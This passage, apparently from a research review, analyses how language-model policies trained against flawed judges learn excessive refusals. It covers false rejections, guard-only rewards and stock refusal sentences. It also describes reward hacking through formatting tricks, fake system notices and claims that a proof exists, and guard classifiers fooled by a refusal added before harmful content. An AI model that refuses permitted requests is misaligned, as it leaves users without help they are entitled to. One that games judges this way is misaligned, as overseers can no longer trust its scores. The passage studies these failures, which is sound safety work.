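The untrained policy gave such answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses, too rarely for training to reinforce them. Lyu and colleagues therefore added examples to a short round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. Each type of answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning data, and the researchers rotated these amounts across three starting policies. They then trained these policies, which had different habits, against the same judge with the same flaws.

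The main experiment used seven judges, and policies exploited at least one pattern in 12 of its 36 runs. The pattern they exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six, and was the policy's most common pattern in only two. When exposure was twice as high, exploitation began in roughly half as many steps.

Six additional runs tested the formula more directly. Each used two patterns, one the policy produced more often and one the judge accepted more often. The table shows one run of each pair.

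| Judge | Pattern | Policy's rate | Judge's acceptance | Exposure per step | Exploited from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Opening brace | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Boast of advanced analysis | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Claim that a proof exists | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | Never |
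| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Claim that a proof exists | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | Never |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. The judge's acceptance rate stayed at 90%, but the claim that a proof exists lost to the boast when the policy rarely made that claim and beat the fake notice when the policy made it more often.

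Exposure also helps to explain why the judge that Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned became more accurate but easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues used both the original and fine-tuned versions of that judge. The fine-tuned version accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the original in one.

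Fixing a single flaw may not help for long. In four runs, a rule automatically rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run, and the policy began exploiting another pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of the four runs.

The prediction covers only the start of exploitation. In six runs, counting the additional ones, the policy later exploited a second pattern, which the judge accepted more often than the first. Early in training, how often the policy produces each pattern determines which one collects rewards soonest. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, a new one gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the first.

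The hybrid answers from the worked example, which refuse and then supply the harmful content, give a rough idea of the scale in safety training. In Lee and colleagues' runs, about 102 of the 256 answers per step responded to harmful prompts. If 2% of those were hybrids and the judge passed them all, their exposure would be about 2 per step. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation at exposures as low as 1.92 in their main runs, though that threshold may differ for other models and tasks.

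A developer can calculate exposure only for patterns that someone has thought to test. Probably no one would have thought to test for the invented platform policy in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Lyu and colleagues used only one small policy model, and in the main runs the planted examples made up about a quarter of its fine-tuning data.

### Why hard prompts reward flaws more

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, seven had a policy that exploited a flaw only on the hard problems, and none had one that did so only on the easy problems.

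GRPO's scoring offers an explanation. Suppose the judge gives a reward of one or zero and accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group. The average reward is q, so an accepted answer is 1 − q above the average. There are 8q such answers, and the other 8(1 − q) are each q below the average. The squared differences therefore add up to

8q(1 − q)² + 8(1 − q)q² = 8q(1 − q)

The software divides this sum by seven, one less than the number of answers, and takes the square root to get the standard deviation. An accepted answer's advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces it, is then

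(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

If the judge accepts one answer in eight, q is 0.125 and the advantage is √6.125, or about 2.47. If it accepts six, q is 0.75 and the advantage is √0.292, or about 0.54. The same worthless answer thus gets a push 4.6 times as strong when almost everything else in its group fails. (Dividing by eight instead of seven, as in the forged-prescription example, would give 2.65 and 0.58.)

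In the first ten steps, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. On average, an accepted answer's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantage would be 1 minus the acceptance rate, which is still about twice as large on the hard problems. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole result.

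The formula also implies that, on average, training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. Among the runs with a blocked pattern, exposure predicted the wrong winner only once. In that run, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the policy's answers overall 26% of the time, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

In safety training with pass/fail rewards, a prompt is hard in this sense if the judge rejects most of the answers to it. The policy may still be complying with a harmful request, or the judge may be wrong. Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, and the judge wrongly rejects seven helpful answers and passes one refusal. The refusal gets an advantage of 2.47, and each helpful answer gets −0.35. If the judge had wrongly rejected only two of eight answers, each accepted answer would have got 0.54.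 False rejections can therefore teach refusal most strongly on the prompts where the judge makes the most of them.

### Doubts about one kind of question

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) examined what a policy learns from such false rejections when it is allowed to decline. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than declining only if the judge had a more than 50% chance of accepting the answer. The 814 runs used an answer key, several language-model judges and judges with errors set by hand.

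The judges, most of them similar in size to the policies, had no access to the correct answers. At their usual setting, they accepted so many wrong answers that the policies learned to answer almost everything. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, the judges accepted only about 35% of the untrained policy's answers and rejected some that they rated as very probably correct. For example, a Qwen judge with a 98% threshold rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it gave that answer a 96% chance of being correct.

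Among the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. The Llama policy answered 12 of them correctly, and this judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the policy said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known before. It still answered almost all questions about the capitals of present-day countries.

To test whether those few verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance copied another strict judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers. The table shows the share of known capitals of former states that each policy then refused to give when asked questions outside the training data.

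| Correct training answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The effect does not require an unusually strict judge. Yue and Vance repeated the test with the Llama policy and a judge that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Averaged over three runs each, the policy refused 5% of questions about former-state capitals when the judge accepted the 12 answers and 90% when the judge rejected them.

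The policies also separated the two kinds of question more sharply than their judges did. At the strictest setting, Llama policies refused to give 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that their own judge would have accepted, but gave most of the present-day capitals that it would have rejected. A judge that is merely stricter on one kind of question can thus produce a policy that almost never answers such questions.

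The same thing happened with questions asking which country a place is in. On new questions, Llama policies refused to answer 83% of those they had previously answered correctly with near certainty. The figure was 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

### A loss that the usual measurements miss

Overall results gave little sign of the missing category. In the test with the more lenient judge, policies said "I don't know" to 8% of ordinary new questions when the 12 answers had been accepted and 6% when they had been rejected. Their average rewards, recalculated with the answer key, were 74.1 and 71.4 respectively on a scale of 0 to 100. Compared with equally strict random rejections, strict judges in general changed which answers the policies withheld but did not make them withhold more known answers.

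Before training, a developer can check for the problem by sampling the untrained policy, keeping the answers it gives consistently, and counting how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. After training, the developer also has to count refusals for each kind of question.

A majority vote did not solve the problem. Yue and Vance combined five judges from different developers and set the group to be as strict as the single judges. The group distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, but it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former-state answers. The resulting Llama and Qwen policies refused 95% and 85% of the former-state capitals they had known. The judges largely rejected the same answers. On the main set of questions, at least two of three other judges also rejected 76% to 88% of the correct answers that a given judge rejected. A more lenient vote would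 have rejected only two to four of the 12 former-state answers, but Yue and Vance did not train with it.

When Yue and Vance prevented the policies trained by four strict judges from writing "I don't know", the policies gave the right capital for 95% (Llama) and 90% (Qwen) of the questions they had refused. For most of these questions, then, training had changed only whether the policies answered.

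This result comes from runs with a fairly strong KL penalty, which held the policies near their starting point. In two Llama runs without the penalty, under a lenient judge, accuracy on new questions fell from 75% to 39%. Accuracy also fell when the error was broader. On one set of questions, the answer key itself wrongly rejected more than a third of correct answers, across all kinds of question. After training, four of six Qwen policies said "I don't know" to everything. Even when prevented from refusing, those four answered only 4% of the questions correctly, compared with 26% before training.

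### Which errors spread to new questions

The policy exploited a judge's mistakes about single answers mostly on the questions it had trained on. Yue and Vance built one judge that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After the policy trained against it, this judge accepted about 84% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions but only about 35% of those to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

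The table compares errors by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A ratio of 0 means that the error had no effect on new questions, and 1 means that it affected them as much as the training questions.

| Judge's error | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepting an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Rejecting correct answers to an arbitrary half of the questions of each type | 0.04 |
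| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| A strict judge's own rejections of correct answers | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| Accepting wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 |
| Accepting wrong answers because they are long | 0.67 |
| Rejecting most correct answers to certain types of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

A judge's error spreads to new questions if it depends on a feature that the policy can recognise in those questions or reproduce in its answers. For example, the policy can change the length of its answer to any question, but a false capital that the judge accepts for one country doesn't help with a question about another.

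Correct verdicts did not carry over much to new questions either. On these, training with the answer key or with Claude Sonnet as the judge corrected only about one more answer in a hundred than rewarding the policy for agreeing with its own earlier majority answer. A judge's knowledge of individual facts may therefore have little effect on what the policy does outside the training questions.

This seems to conflict with Zhou's finding that policies made more judge-approved errors on new mathematics problems. A possible explanation is that a convincing way of writing out a solution is also a form, and the policy can use it on any problem. The two studies also used different tasks and training methods.

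False rejections also had different effects, mostly delaying learning in Egashira and colleagues' experiments but removing whole categories of answers in Yue and Vance's. The policies doing sums earned nothing by declining to answer, so they had to find another way to give a correct answer. The policies answering factual questions could always earn half a point with "I don't know". Refusal training offers a similar fallback, because a judge that wrongly rejects helpful answers to a harmless request may still accept a refusal.

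### An attempt to test refusals

Yue and Vance tried to extend their work to safety. They had two untrained models answer or refuse 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests from ten categories, and two judges scored the responses. They expected the judges to reject harmless answers mainly in certain categories, but no category's rejection rate was more than ten percentage points above the median. Without a concentrated error for a policy to learn, the task could not test the mechanism, so they did not train a policy on it.

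It is therefore still unclear whether doubts about a kind of request spread in refusal training as they did with factual questions. Later experiments with guard classifiers measure over-refusal but do not edit individual verdicts to find its source.

A judge's errors can also be concentrated on a narrow topic even when its rejection rate is even across ten categories. On the factual questions, the judges rejected only 18% of the correct answers about capitals that the Llama policy had given with near certainty, one of the lowest rates for any type of question. Most of those questions were about familiar countries, so the low overall rate hid the concentration of rejections on former states. Similarly, a judge could accept most harmless answers about computing and still reject nearly every one about killing a process.

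## Safety-training experiments: too many refusals

Yue and Vance stopped before training any policy on safety, but other researchers have trained policies to refuse and then counted the refusals. Excessive refusals have three likely causes. The reward may give no credit for helpfulness, the judge may wrongly reject good answers to harmless requests, or the policy may settle on a stock refusal for any request that looks similar. The distinction matters because adding a helpfulness reward, for example, will not correct a judge that keeps rejecting one kind of harmless answer. Most experiments involve more than one of these causes.

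### Why refusal is the easiest high score

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) contrasts safety training with mathematics. A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, so the policy has to solve it. A request for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail has countless harmless replies that can all earn the full safety score, such as an apology, a remark that cocktails are sweet, or a blank response. The same apology works equally well on other harmful prompts.

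Refusing is the safest way for the policy to earn reward, even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a user asks how burglars get past locks, and the policy writes four refusals and four general explanations. The judge correctly rejects one explanation for giving too much detail and passes the other seven answers. Under GRPO, each passing answer gets an advantage of +0.35 and the rejected one gets −2.47. The refusals average +0.35 and the explanations −0.35, so training makes refusal more likely, although three of the explanations were safe and more useful.

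In early runs, Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy only on harmful prompts, with a safety reward. The reward quickly reached its ceiling, the answers became much shorter, and the policy began refusing harmless and ambiguous requests as well. Nothing in the training discouraged needless refusals, because it included no harmless prompts and no helpfulness reward.

### Rewarding a guard classifier's "safe" label

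The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* measures the same problem with a guard classifier as the judge. The policy was Qwen3-4B, which can either reason in writing before it answers ("thinking" mode) or answer immediately. The first reward used only the guard's safety labels:

Guard-only reward = 1 if the guard labels both the reasoning and the final answer "safe", and 0 otherwise

A "controversial" label counted as a failure. The second reward, called the hybrid reward, added a helpfulness score, w, from a separate reward model called WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

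- If the reasoning or the answer is unsafe, the reward is the lower of −10 and w.
- If the answer is a refusal, the reward is the lower of −5 and w.
- Otherwise, the reward is w.

Suppose a group contains harmful instructions with a helpfulness score of 3, a polite refusal with a score of 1, and a safe answer that does not refuse, with a score of −1. Their hybrid rewards are −10, −5 and −1. The refusal gets a higher reward than the harmful instructions but a lower one than the safe answer, even though the safe answer scored lower for helpfulness.

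The Qwen Team trained the policy with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that adjusts the probability of whole answers instead of single tokens. The team dropped prompts that gave no training signal, which left 13,700 examples for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode, all of them harmful prompts.

The team tested the policy with two other models rather than the judge used to train it. WildGuard labelled both safety and refusals, and the much larger Qwen3-235B labelled safety as a second check. The last column gives the policy's score on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, as judged by GPT-4.1.

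| Mode | Reward | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Refused | Arena-Hard-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | Before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Non-thinking | Guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Non-thinking | Hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Thinking | Before training | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Thinking | Guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
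| Thinking | Hybrid | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

The refusal rate of 96.6% mostly reflects refusals of harmful prompts, because the test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones. A policy that refused every harmful prompt and answered every benign one would have a refusal rate of 90.5%, so the figure does not by itself measure over-refusal.

The overall refusal rate does set a minimum for how many benign prompts the policy refused, provided that the rate covers all 2,210 prompts and WildGuard labelled the refusals correctly. A rate of 96.6% means about 2,135 refusals. At most 2,000 of these can be for harmful prompts, so the policy must have refused at least 135 of the 210 benign prompts, or 64%. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 50%. The guard-only reward thus caused severe over-refusal on these prompts. The policy did not refuse everything,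 since its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, hardly changed (from 19.1% to 19.5% in non-thinking mode).

The same calculation is much less informative for the hybrid reward. A rate of 5.3% means about 117 refusals, so the policy may have refused none of the benign prompts or more than half of them. The higher score on Arena-Hard-V2 suggests that it remained helpful on ordinary requests, but few of those requests resemble harmful ones.

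The policy also replied to at least 94% of the harmful prompts without refusing. WildGuard classified almost all of its replies as safe, but Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% of them unsafe. Evaluators are more likely to disagree about partial or redirected answers than about bare refusals, which are easy to recognise as safe. The hybrid formula, as written, also penalises "unsafe" answers but does not mention "controversial" ones, which may have given the policy more freedom to write borderline answers.

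This experiment shows that a reward based only on safety can produce mass refusal. It is less informative about the repair, because the hybrid reward added a helpfulness score and a refusal penalty at the same time. The penalty applied even to correct refusals, and training included no benign prompts, so the policy had little opportunity to learn which requests to refuse. The guard-only runs also treated "controversial" answers strictly, which may have led to the rejection of some acceptable partial answers, so the missing helpfulness term may not explain all of the refusals.

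### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

Kim and colleagues tried two ways to fix the collapse in their early runs. The first was to add harmless prompts, some of them ordinary instructions and others questions that only sounded dangerous. On these prompts, the reward came from a general preference reward model, which scored how well the answer completed the task. On harmful prompts, OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier, rated each answer in several categories of harm. The reward was 1 if the highest rating was below 0.1, and 1 minus that rating otherwise.

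The second repair kept the harmful prompts but scored the responses to them with the preference model instead of the safety classifier. A single score then had to reflect both safety and helpfulness.

The researchers compared the repairs by plotting how often a policy resisted attacks designed to extract harmful answers against how often it answered the harmless questions in XSTest, a public test of over-refusal. For the first repair, they trained policies on 2,000 prompts and varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. A higher share made the policy safer but led to more refusals and shorter reasoning.

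The two repairs and a combination of them produced similar trade-offs between safety and refusals. The split rewards mainly offered a wider range of outcomes, including safer policies that refused more. A single preference reward may therefore work about as well if the developer is satisfied with the balance it produces, but it gives less control over that balance.

Adding the harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous reduced refusals without reducing safety. A helpfulness reward can teach the policy to answer such questions only if they appear in training. Lee and colleagues also use different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, and the next section gives their over-refusal figures.

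Split rewards did not fully eliminate over-refusal. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, two of the same researchers found that their earlier policy still over-refused more than a new one of the same size. They argue that a safety-trained model's written reasoning often just confirms a decision it has already made. Their new method therefore rewards the reasoning for exploring harmful interpretations of a harmful request, up to a limit, and rewards the final answer for being safe. Training still includes harmless prompts to keep the model from collapsing into strict refusals.

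In an early version of this method, training on harmful prompts also affected responses to harmless ones. This version applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole response. The policy's reasoning became increasingly harmful, even on ordinary instructions, and its answers to those instructions became less helpful. The safety score for answers to harmful prompts had levelled off much earlier and did not reflect these changes. The final method avoids the problem by applying each reward only to its own part of the response.

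### When the reward favours refusal in doubtful cases

A reward can penalise needless refusals and still teach them. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on questions about images. A set of rules supplied the reward, so the judge in these runs was a program. The simplest version used the prompt's risk label and a search for common refusal phrases:

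| Prompt | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

On a benign prompt, answering earns 3 points more than refusing. On a risky prompt, refusing earns 6 points more than answering. If p is the probability that a prompt is risky, and all other prompts are benign, the expected advantage of refusing is

6p − 3(1 − p) = 9p − 3

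Refusing earns more reward than answering whenever the probability p that a prompt is risky exceeds one third. In the training set without ambiguous prompts, 36% were risky, so a policy that could not tell risky prompts from benign ones would earn more by refusing everything. The reward also deducted 0.01 for each word, so if a full answer is 100 words longer than a refusal, the threshold falls to 22%. A policy that can partly distinguish the prompts would still refuse many benign ones that look slightly suspicious.

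A second version of the reward scored refusing an ambiguous prompt slightly lower than answering it. It also halved the weight of these outcome scores and added up to 3 points for words that appeared in a reference answer. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then labelled the trained policies' responses as reward hacking or not. Its instructions defined hacking to include needless refusals, short templated refusals, irrelevant answers and answers that were too cautious to help. A correct refusal of a risky prompt did not count as hacking.

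| Policy size | Outcome reward | With reference answer | With reference answer, ambiguous prompts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 15.8% |

Under the outcome reward, adding ambiguous prompts raised the rate to 48.1% for the 2B policy and 39.3% for the 4B policy. These rates include other failures as well as refusals, but Yao and colleagues also found more refusals when they added ambiguous prompts.

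Without ambiguous prompts, the second reward's outcome scores still favour refusal once the probability of risk exceeds 36%, nearly the same threshold as before. Most of the improvement in that setting therefore probably came from the reference answers. They gave the policy an incentive to answer benign prompts properly, which the outcome reward did not.

Larger models did better under both rewards, perhaps partly because they could distinguish the prompts more reliably. The 32B policy trained with the outcome reward still gave a worse response than its starting version on 54.9% of test prompts, as judged by the larger model.

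A language-model judge can similarly favour refusals despite instructions to the contrary. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, the judge, GPT-4o, ranked a refusal second of four when the user had asked for a summary of research on sound frequencies in therapy.

The refusal ranked second to the attempt that used the available research file, and would have ranked first without it. Training against a judge may therefore reinforce refusal mainly on tasks where the policy rarely gives a good answer, even if the judge always ranks a good answer above a refusal.

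This is a single example, and the refusal rates after training do not show a consistent effect. The table shows how often the policies refused benign tasks that they had to complete with software tools.

| Policy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13% | 23% |
| Phi-4 14B | 43% | 19% |
| Qwen3 30B | 34% | 39% |

Training greatly reduced Phi-4's refusals of benign tasks, which had been far too frequent, but its refusal rate on harmful tasks also fell, from 94% to 88%. Six further training runs of Qwen2.5 with identical settings produced models that refused between 8% and 31% of benign tasks. With Kimi-K2 as the judge instead of GPT-4o, the rate was 24%, well within that range. Chance could therefore account for the smaller changes in the table and for the difference between the judges.

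Yue and Vance's experiment on the capitals of former states is still the clearest evidence that false rejections cause a policy to refuse. No comparable experiment exists for refusal training.

### Collapse onto a stock refusal

A model may also learn to refuse many requests in the same way. This happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment with general instruction training, where refusals cited an invented platform policy. Yao and colleagues tested an extreme case by giving 5 points for one exact sentence of apology and refusal, whatever the request. Other answers containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1 point, and everything else lost 1 point. Long answers lost more points.

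After training with GRPO, between 48% and 53% of responses counted as hacking, depending on policy size. With RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, the rate was 67% to 68%. With DAPO, the rate fell from 67% for a 2B policy to 46% for an 8B policy.

Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower rate to its division by the standard deviation. If one answer in a group of eight earns 5 points and the rest lose 1, RLOO gives that answer an advantage of 6. GRPO gives it 2.47, the same as if it had earned 1 point and the others 0. The large bonus therefore has no extra effect under GRPO, but the policy still learns the sentence. Because the reward explicitly favoured that sentence, the test shows how policies respond to such a preference, not how often real judges have one.

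Stock wording in refusals can cause over-refusal even without reinforcement learning. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. They kept the safety requests the same but rewrote the refusals as a stock sentence, an explanation of the danger, or both. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless questions with alarming words, and MaliciousInstruct contains harmful requests.

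| Refusals in the training data | Harmless answered (XSTest) | Harmless answered (OKTest) | Harmful fulfilled (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 44% | 2% |
| Explanation, then stock sentence | 60% | 54% | 4% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 60% | 6% |
| Explanation naming the requested act | 80% | 72% | 5% |

The model trained on a stock sentence followed by an explanation refused to say how to blow up a balloon, while the one trained only on explanations gave instructions. Both refused to help blow up a house. Kim and Kim conclude that repeating one sentence after many harmful requests teaches the model to associate the sentence with superficial features of those requests, such as the words "blow up". Removing the sentence from training made the model slightly less safe on this test, but not on another set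 of harmful requests, where it fulfilled 2% with or without the sentence.

These models were trained without a judge, but the result is relevant to best-of-N selection for training data. In the forged-prescription example, the judge scored the flat refusal only slightly above the refusal that included useful advice. Selecting the top-scoring answer for every harmful prompt would still fill the training set with flat refusals.

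### Scoring helpfulness within the limits of safety

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that rewards safe, informative responses rather than only refusals. The best-documented example is OpenAI's safe-completion training, which multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal or offering a safe alternative.

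In an example with invented scores, harmful instructions with h = 1 and s = 0 earn 0, a bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a refusal with useful alternatives, with h = 0.6 and s = 1, earns 0.6. If the developer added the scores instead of multiplying them, the harmful instructions would earn 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1. Multiplication prevents helpfulness from compensating for a completely unsafe answer. It can still favour a mild violation, because an answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8 earns 0.72, more than the refusal with alternatives.

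Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one with traditional refusal training and one with safe completions. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times. A reasoning model labelled each answer safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4, with a bare refusal scoring 1.

Safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, where the information could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts. On malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point because the model replaced bare refusals with explanations and safe alternatives. On benign prompts, where over-refusal would appear, the improvement in helpfulness was statistically significant but small.

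Safety declined slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity. The reward's tolerance of mild violations may have contributed, and Yuan and colleagues believe the additional failures were probably less severe. The training examples changed as well as the reward. The safe-completion model first learned from examples of direct answers, restricted answers and refusals with alternatives, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole training method rather than the reward formula alone.

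Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's safety policy compared the safe-completion model with the refusal-trained model on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful on 53% of prompts and the refusal-trained model more helpful on 30%. These results are useful support because the reviewers were independent of the automated graders and their instructions.

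A further test used 620 prompts related to biological risks, including harmless ones that sounded dangerous. The safe-completion model was as safe as the refusal-trained one and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. OpenAI's released models showed a larger difference on these prompts. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Those two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the change in safety training may explain only part of that gap.

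## Safety-training experiments: harmful answers that the judge passes

Training against a judge can also preserve harmful answers, or make them more common, if the judge passes them as safe. The judge's own scores do not reveal this missed harm, so researchers have to look for it with other models or people. Most have tested judges on fixed sets of answers, but Lee and colleagues also tracked missed harm during refusal training.

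### Refusal language in harmful answers

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined two public sets of labelled examples for guard classifiers. WildGuardMix, the training data for WildGuard, has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. All 10,651 refusals among them are labelled "unharmful". In the other set, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". Developers often collect the safe responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and the harmful ones from models without it.

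A classifier can do well on such data by treating any refusal as a sign of safety. That rule fails on hybrid answers like those in the worked example, which refuse and then supply the harmful content. To test whether classifiers use this rule, Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful answers and added a short refusal to the start of each, leaving the rest unchanged. They tried three wordings and counted how often at least one changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they repeated the test with three sentences that were not refusals.

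| Guard classifier | Verdict changed by a refusal | Verdict changed by another sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B, trained on GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B, trained on more varied data | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, trained on more varied data | 4.9% | 3.6% |

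WildGuard flagged 67% of the unchanged answers, so the refusals could undo more than half of its correct verdicts. The two Nemotron guards were trained on data whose safe responses include, besides refusals, explanations of the harm, offers of other help and changes of subject. A refusal changed hardly more of their verdicts than an unrelated sentence did. This comparison is consistent with the training data having caused the flaw, but does not prove it, because the guards also differ in other ways.

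Feng and colleagues reduced the flaw after training by switching off about 9% of WildGuard's internal components. The figure fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, and accuracy on unchanged answers stayed about the same.

*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found a similar weakness in a prompted judge that scores how harmful an answer is. On average, the judge rated harmful answers that began with a refusal as less harmful than irrelevant replies or replies that repeated the prompt. Another prompted judge, told to ignore disclaimers, ranked the replies correctly.

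The experimenters supplied the answers in these tests, so the results cannot show whether a policy would write such answers during training. They also cannot show whether the reward would favour such answers, because a judge can pass a hybrid answer and still score it slightly below a plain refusal.

### Six rewards for the same training

Lee and colleagues trained two policies, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with the GRPO loop described at the start. They compared six rewards:

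- Probability. On harmful prompts, the reward is one minus Jev's estimated probability of harm.
- Pass/fail. The reward is one if the same estimate is below 0.5, and zero otherwise.
- Probability with delegation. Jev's estimate sets the reward when Jev is confident. Otherwise a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, gives a yes/no verdict.
- Second judge only. GPT-4o-mini gives a yes/no verdict on every answer to a harmful prompt.
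- Probability with helpfulness. Answers to other prompts also earn reward for being helpful, as rated by Jev.
- WildGuard. WildGuard's probabilities replace Jev's on all prompts.

Every reward also penalised refusals of harmless prompts. Each combination of policy and reward had two runs with different random seeds, but the pass/fail and WildGuard rewards were used only with Llama. Three more Llama runs used the probability reward with a different learning rate or KL penalty. In total, 11 runs used Jev's probability for all harmful prompts, and four of those included the helpfulness term.

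Jev counted as confident when its estimate was below 7% or at least 93%. Before training, Lee and colleagues tested it on 267 responses that humans had labelled harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of them (11.2%). It never confidently flagged a harmless response, so all its confident errors were ones that a policy could exploit.

Other guards made many of the same errors as Jev. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently passed, Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 15 and WildGuard passed 16, whereas independent errors would have produced an overlap of about three. A newer version of Jev confidently passed 29 harmful responses instead of 30. Adding a sentence that described the response as safe changed none of Jev's confident verdicts on harmful responses.

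### The share and the amount of missed harm

During training, two reference judges scored the policy's answers without affecting the reward. The main one was Qwen3Guard 8B, whose "controversial" label counted as safe. The other was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A confident miss was an answer that a reference judge called harmful and the training judge confidently passed. Lee and colleagues then calculated two measures:

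Share of missed harm = confident misses / all harmful answers to harmful prompts

Amount of missed harm = confident misses / all answers to harmful prompts

In the main Llama run with the probability reward, Qwen3Guard flagged 10.3% of the answers to harmful prompts as harmful during the first 50 steps and 3.0% during the second half of training. The proportion of all answers to these prompts that Qwen3Guard flagged but the judge confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. Other harmful answers declined faster, so the share of harmful answers that the judge missed rose from 14% to 18%.

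The same pattern appeared in most of the other runs. The amount fell in all 11 runs when measured with Jev's probability, significantly so in seven, and in 10 of the 11 when gpt-oss-120b was the reference. Lee and colleagues compared the share under four definitions of harm, which required a harmful verdict from one judge, the other judge, both, or either. The share rose in 37 of the 44 comparisons, but only 18 of the increases were statistically significant, and the comparisons overlap heavily.

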